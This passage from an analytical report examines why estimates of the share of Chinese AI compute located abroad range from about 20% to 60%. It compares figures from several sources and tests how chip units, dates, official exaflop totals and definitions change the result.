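Even complete applications would leave out some of the compute. They would not cover exempt recommender systems, clusters below the limit and perhaps rentals in the United States. They would also omit operators that dropped their Chinese customers before February or ignored the rule. Some operators may apply for clusters they have not finished building, which would inflate the total, so BIS would have to separate chips in use from chips on order.

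The public may never see the result, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 generally keeps information from licence applications confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Congressional committees can request the information, and Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense oversight of the administration's chip policy. BIS could also publish a national total without naming any company, but it did not promise one when it announced the rule.

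BIS will post comments on the rule online, and these may provide more information. Companies can ask BIS to withhold confidential parts, but they must also supply a public version. Morrison Foerster has advised companies to comment on the 12 million TPP limit and on how BIS adds up linked data centres. A cloud company that wants a higher limit would have reason to say how much of its business the current limit affects.

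## Why the estimates differ: definitions, dates and units

Figures from ChinaTalk, IFP and King imply offshore shares of 22% to 38% for 2025 and 2026.

| Estimate | Date | Reached abroad (H100e) | Total (H100e) | Offshore share | US data centres | Smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | Published April 2026, chips in China mostly to the end of 2025 | 1.03 million | 2.84 million | 36% | Included | Included |
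| IFP | End of 2026 | 1.0 million | 4.6 million | 22% | Unclear | Included |
| IFP, forecast without the November rule | End of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% | Unclear | Included |
| King | May 2026 | 0.67 million | About 1.8 million | 38% | Unclear | Apparently left out |

King gives no total, but her boost of over 60% implies about 1.8 million.

### The same million, divided by different totals

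ChinaTalk and IFP both put China's compute abroad at about a million H100e, but ChinaTalk puts its compute at home at 1.8 million and IFP at 3.6 million. Combining IFP's figure for compute abroad with ChinaTalk's for compute at home gives a share abroad of 36%, and the opposite combination gives 22%.

The two home totals differ by 1.8 million H100e. Chinese-designed chips account for about 1.2 million of that gap, and smuggled chips for most of the rest. Much of the gap is a year's growth. IFP's forecast implies that Chinese-designed chips will add about 1.0 million H100e in 2027. If they added as much in 2026, and smugglers brought in another 350,000, ChinaTalk's home total would have grown to about 3.2 million by the end of 2026. That would close three-quarters of the gap, or somewhat less if Chinese factories produced fewer chips in 2026 than IFP expects for 2027.

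ChinaTalk's figure of a million for the compute abroad is for the end of 2025, and IFP's figure is for the end of 2026. If both are right, Chinese companies added nothing abroad during 2026, even though operators were building large clusters for them that year. At least one of the figures is probably wrong for its date.

ChinaTalk may have included clusters that were not yet running. If only 600,000 H100e, the bottom of its range, were in use at the end of 2025, the share was about 25% then and hardly changed in 2026. IFP's figure may instead be too low. If ChinaTalk was right and compute abroad doubled in 2026, as compute at home did according to these figures, the share at the end of 2026 would still be 36%. The first explanation seems more likely, because the Oracle cluster that makes up much of the known compute was not projected to reach its full size until summer 2026.

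A figure for China's "total" compute may also leave out chips abroad. Epoch AI describes its median of 660,000 smuggled H100e as roughly a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of about 2 million, counting only chips in China. ChinaTalk's figure for remote compute would add 51% to that total, which makes the offshore share 34% of the two combined.

### Counting H20s by memory instead of arithmetic

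All of these figures are in H100 equivalents (H100e), which measure arithmetic speed. The choice of unit matters most for the H20. ChinaTalk counts 1,495,352 H20s, more than any other chip in its estimate, but they come to only 224,000 H100e. This conversion matches Nvidia's specifications, which list 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H20 and 1,979 trillion for the H100, a ratio of 0.15.

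Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processor, gives a very different result. The H20 moves 4.0 terabytes per second and the standard server version of the H100 moves 3.35:

1,495,352 × 4.0 / 3.35 ≈ 1,785,000 H100e

That is 1.56 million more than before. With everything else fixed, the offshore share becomes:

1,026 / (2,842 + 1,562) = 1,026 / 4,404 ≈ 23%

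Bandwidth matters because the chip has to read a language model's active weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory for every new token it generates. Suppose a model uses 40 billion weights for each token, at one byte each. An H20 can read them in 10 milliseconds and an H100 in 12, so the H20 is slightly faster for a single user. When reading a long prompt, the chip can process many tokens each time it reads the weights, so arithmetic is the main limit. A prompt of 10,000 tokens takes about 800 trillion operations, which at peak speed is 0.4 seconds on an H100 and 2.7 seconds on an H20. Training is also mostly limited by arithmetic.

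IFP's paper on chip exports described the newer H200 as almost six times as powerful as the H20. By Nvidia's specifications, the H200 has 6.7 times the arithmetic speed but only 1.2 times the memory bandwidth.

The 23% mixes two units, however, because it measures the H20s by bandwidth and every other chip by arithmetic. A consistent estimate also needs the other chips' bandwidth. The A100 moves about 2.0 terabytes per second, the H800 3.35 and the B200 8.0. Huawei's 910B and 910C reportedly move 1.6 and 3.2. The table assumes that all the chips abroad, and those smuggled in 2025, are B200s. It keeps the arithmetic values for the smaller Chinese designers' chips, because their bandwidth is harder to establish.

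| Source | H100e by arithmetic | H100e by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 2,150,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 440,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 1,110,000 |
| Compute reached abroad | 1,026,000 | 980,000 |
| Offshore share | 36% | 21% |

The consistent share is only two points lower than the simple one, since the H20s account for nearly all of the change. It may still be slightly too high, because Alibaba's 470,000 chips count as only 70,500 H100e. If each had half the bandwidth of an H100, the share would fall to about 20%.

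The same correction, adding 1.56 million H100e to the totals, would also lower IFP's share for the end of 2026 from 22% to 16%, and King's from 38% to 20%.

Neither unit suits every purpose. In the Epoch AI article *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman treat both computational power and data transfer as crucial for AI work. Even for serving users, 21% is probably too low, because a busy provider answers many people in one batch and reads the weights once for all of them, so the chip spends more of its time on arithmetic. Giving the H20 the average of its two values would put the share at 28%.

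For training large models, the share is higher than 36%. Chinese labs rarely pre-train such models on domestic chips, and the H20 is slow at it. Leaving out both, along with AMD's few chips, leaves about 670,000 H100e inside China, made up of A100s, A800s, H800s and smuggled chips:

1,026 / (669 + 1,026) ≈ 61%

This assumes that all the chips abroad are suitable for training, which overstates the training compute there if many of them are in small clusters. But some smuggled chips are probably in small clusters too. A Chinese developer planning its next large model may therefore depend on foreign data centres for much more of its training compute than the national share of 36%.

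### China's official totals

An official count of the compute inside China would make the denominator much more certain. The best candidate is the National Data Administration's figure of 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. Its value in H100e depends on the number format used, and including 32-bit formats makes the range of possible values much wider than it would be with 8-bit and 16-bit formats alone.

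| Format of the official figure | Speed of one H100 (teraflops) | H100e in China | Offshore share, with ChinaTalk's remote median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 0.8 million | 56% |
| 16-bit | 989 | 1.6 million | 39% |
| 32-bit, on the chip's matrix hardware | 495 | 3.2 million | 24% |
| 32-bit, on its ordinary hardware | 67 | 23.7 million | 4% |

The last row is impossible, since chipmakers had sold only about 20 million H100e worldwide. Of the others, 16-bit is the most plausible, because Chinese agencies usually state AI compute in that format. The H100's speed can be checked using total processing performance, the measure in American export rules. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million units of it with about 50,000 H100s, or 15,800 per chip. Dividing by 16 bits gives 988 teraflops.

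The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the American intelligence company Strider and the Washington think tank SCSP, cites an older official Chinese target of 105 exaflops of AI compute for 2025. The year-end figure was 15 times as high. If the target referred to 16-bit arithmetic, it would equal only about 106,000 H100s, fewer than the number of H800s that Chinese companies bought in a single year before October 2023. The target probably used a different format or covered fewer machines. If it referred to ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it would equal almost 1.6 million H100s, very close to the 16-bit reading of the later figure. That match may be a coincidence, but a change of format alone could account for the whole difference.

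Even if the number format were confirmed, some data-centre operators may have reported their chips in a different one. Some may also have used Nvidia's higher advertised speeds, which are double because they assume that the chip can skip zeros in the data. If they all did, 1,590 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic would be only 0.8 million H100e.

ChinaTalk's three sources of compute inside China add up to about 1,800 exaflops at 16-bit speed, or 1,350 without the smuggled chips. The official figure of 1,590 is close to halfway between these totals, so it does not help establish how many chips smugglers brought in.

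The next official annual total could be a better test of IFP's estimate. IFP's figure of 3.6 million H100e inside China at the end of 2026 equals about 3,560 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, more than double the official figure for a year earlier. If China reports only 2,400 exaflops on the same basis, compute at home would be about 2.4 million H100e, and IFP's 1 million H100e abroad would be 29% of the total instead of 22%.

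### What counts as compute abroad

**Foreign users.** Chips that a Chinese company uses abroad count towards the offshore share even if they serve people outside China. But it makes sense to leave those chips out when estimating how much foreign compute supports AI in China. Removing a quarter of ChinaTalk's remote compute would lower the share to 30%, and removing half would lower it to 22%.

The true fraction is unknown, but training seems to account for much of the use. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Several people in the data-centre industry told the Chinese business magazine Caijing that many Chinese AI companies train abroad and run inference at home, the usual compromise, known as "外训内推" (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a 2026 report on the risks of using compute in Southeast Asia). This is better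 evidence of what companies do with new models than of how many chips they use for each purpose. TikTok alone could use a great many chips that no one calls AI infrastructure.

The offshore share should exclude chips that other companies use to run Chinese models for their own customers. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that America's lead in computing infrastructure also helps Chinese models spread. Developers such as Moonshot publish their models' weights, so an American cloud company can run a Chinese model for American customers. The Chinese developer doesn't get to use those chips, so counting them would measure the popularity of Chinese models. If Moonshot rents the same chips to serve its own customers, they belong in the offshore share.

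ChinaTalk's estimate includes chips in the United States. Its third-country share is 32% if those chips make up a tenth of the remote compute, or 27% if they make up a quarter. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from elsewhere, so the American part isn't limited to rentals.

Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad also complicate international comparisons. Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese firms, so a chip that ByteDance rents in Virginia could be counted in both figures.

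**Shared and reserved capacity.** An estimator can count the chips a customer uses in a shared cloud, the chips its contract guarantees, or all the chips it could rent. If 300,000 of the roughly one million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate were in shared clouds, and Chinese customers used a fifth of them, counting only that fifth would reduce the remote total to 786,000 H100e and the remote share of China's AI compute to 30%.

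Counting customers does not help much in estimating how much compute China uses abroad. According to the Carnegie Endowment, at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through clouds in third countries. An entity that rented eight chips for a month would be included in that count, but would barely affect the total compute.

**Contracts and running chips.** Johor's contracted capacity grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to Structure Research, a research firm cited by Caijing, but some of that capacity had not yet been built. Larger official figures include even more unbuilt capacity. A Malaysian minister gave a figure of 23.5 gigawatts for his country alone, which is more than the roughly 15 gigawatts that *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates for the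 whole Asia-Pacific region outside China at the end of 2026.

If a third of ChinaTalk's remote compute was not running, the remote share of working chips was 27%. Some planned projects will never run. 정 reports that the Emirati company DAMAC cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia a day after the US rule took effect. DAMAC had reportedly supplied Alibaba with Nvidia computing infrastructure. Nanos and colleagues also cite reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips. A contract signed in early 2026 is therefore poor evidence of how much compute its customer will have in 2027.

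**Failed chips.** ChinaTalk's count includes burned-out chips. If 10–20% of the chips in China no longer work and all the chips abroad still work, the offshore share rises to 39–41%.

Whether to count idle chips is harder to decide. A company can switch an idle chip on tomorrow, so leaving it out would understate the compute available. But the incompatible software and poor scheduling that Liang describes can keep weaker chips idle for months, and a company that needs a training cluster may have no practical use for them. If chips abroad are busy 60% of the time and chips in China 30%, counting only the compute in use raises the share abroad from 36% to 53%.

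The evidence for such low use in China is disputed. Everlyn and colleagues tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centres with over 24 gigawatts of capacity, and called the belief that they are empty a lazy assumption. They also found that published estimates of that capacity differ by a factor of 15. But occupancy is only weak evidence that the chips are heavily used, because a data centre can be full of tenants who use their chips very little.

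**Stock and yearly additions.** The offshore share usually covers all the chips in place on one date, but it can also cover only the chips added in one year. In IFP's forecast, 32% of the compute in place at the end of 2027 is abroad, compared with 43% of the compute added that year. The higher figure is a better guide to where Chinese companies would have expanded without the November rule.

King's 60% boost may compare all the chips China rents abroad with only one year's intake of chips at home. The boost implies a domestic base of 1.1 million H100e. That could be a single year's intake, because she writes that researchers have a reasonably good idea of how much compute China produced and acquired in 2025 and how much it will in 2026. More likely, it is a cumulative total that leaves out smuggled chips.

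### Which uncertainties matter most

The table ranks these uncertainties by how much each alone would change ChinaTalk's 36% estimate. The ranges for compute abroad and for each source inside China come from ChinaTalk. The rows on foreign users, unbuilt clusters, American data centres, shared clouds, busy chips and failed chips use the assumptions above, so their order is approximate.

| What changes | Offshore share | What would settle it |
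|---|---|---|
| Measuring by bandwidth, or counting only chips suited to large training runs | 21% to 61% | A choice |
| Compute abroad between 0.6 and 1.8 million H100e | 25% to 50% | Data |
| Counting work done instead of chips | 53% | A choice, then data |
| Using IFP's figures for the end of 2026 | 22% | A choice of date, then data |
| Leaving out chips that serve foreign users | 30% to 22% | A choice, then data |
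| Smuggled chips between 0.19 and 1.35 million H100e | 40% to 27% | Data |
| Leaving out clusters that are not yet running | 27% | A choice, then data |
| Leaving out American data centres | 32% to 27% | A choice, then data |
| Leaving out smuggled chips | 43% | A choice |
| Chinese-designed chips between 0.56 and 1.1 million H100e | 41% to 34% | Data |
| Counting only the used part of shared clouds | 30% | A choice, then data |
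| Removing failed chips in China | 39% to 41% | Data |
| Legal imports between 395,000 and 570,000 H100e | 37% to 35% | Data |

The estimates depend most on which use of compute is being measured. Even with the same perfect list of every chip, someone measuring compute for training and someone measuring compute for chatbots could reach shares 40 percentage points apart.

More data on the amount of compute abroad, especially in Oracle's cluster for ByteDance, would help most. Legal imports already have the best data, and better records of them would barely help.

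Several rows need a decision before anyone can collect the right data. For example, an estimator can decide to leave out the chips that serve TikTok's foreign users, but only ByteDance knows how many chips that is, and it may move chips between TikTok and model training from week to week. If it does, an average over several months would be more informative than a count on one day.

Leaving out a quarter of the remote compute because it serves foreigners lowers the share by six points, and leaving out a third because it is unbuilt lowers it by nine. Doing both leaves about 513,000 H100e abroad and lowers the share to 22%, a drop of 14 points, which is slightly less than the sum of the separate drops. Also using IFP's home total would lower the share to about 12%.
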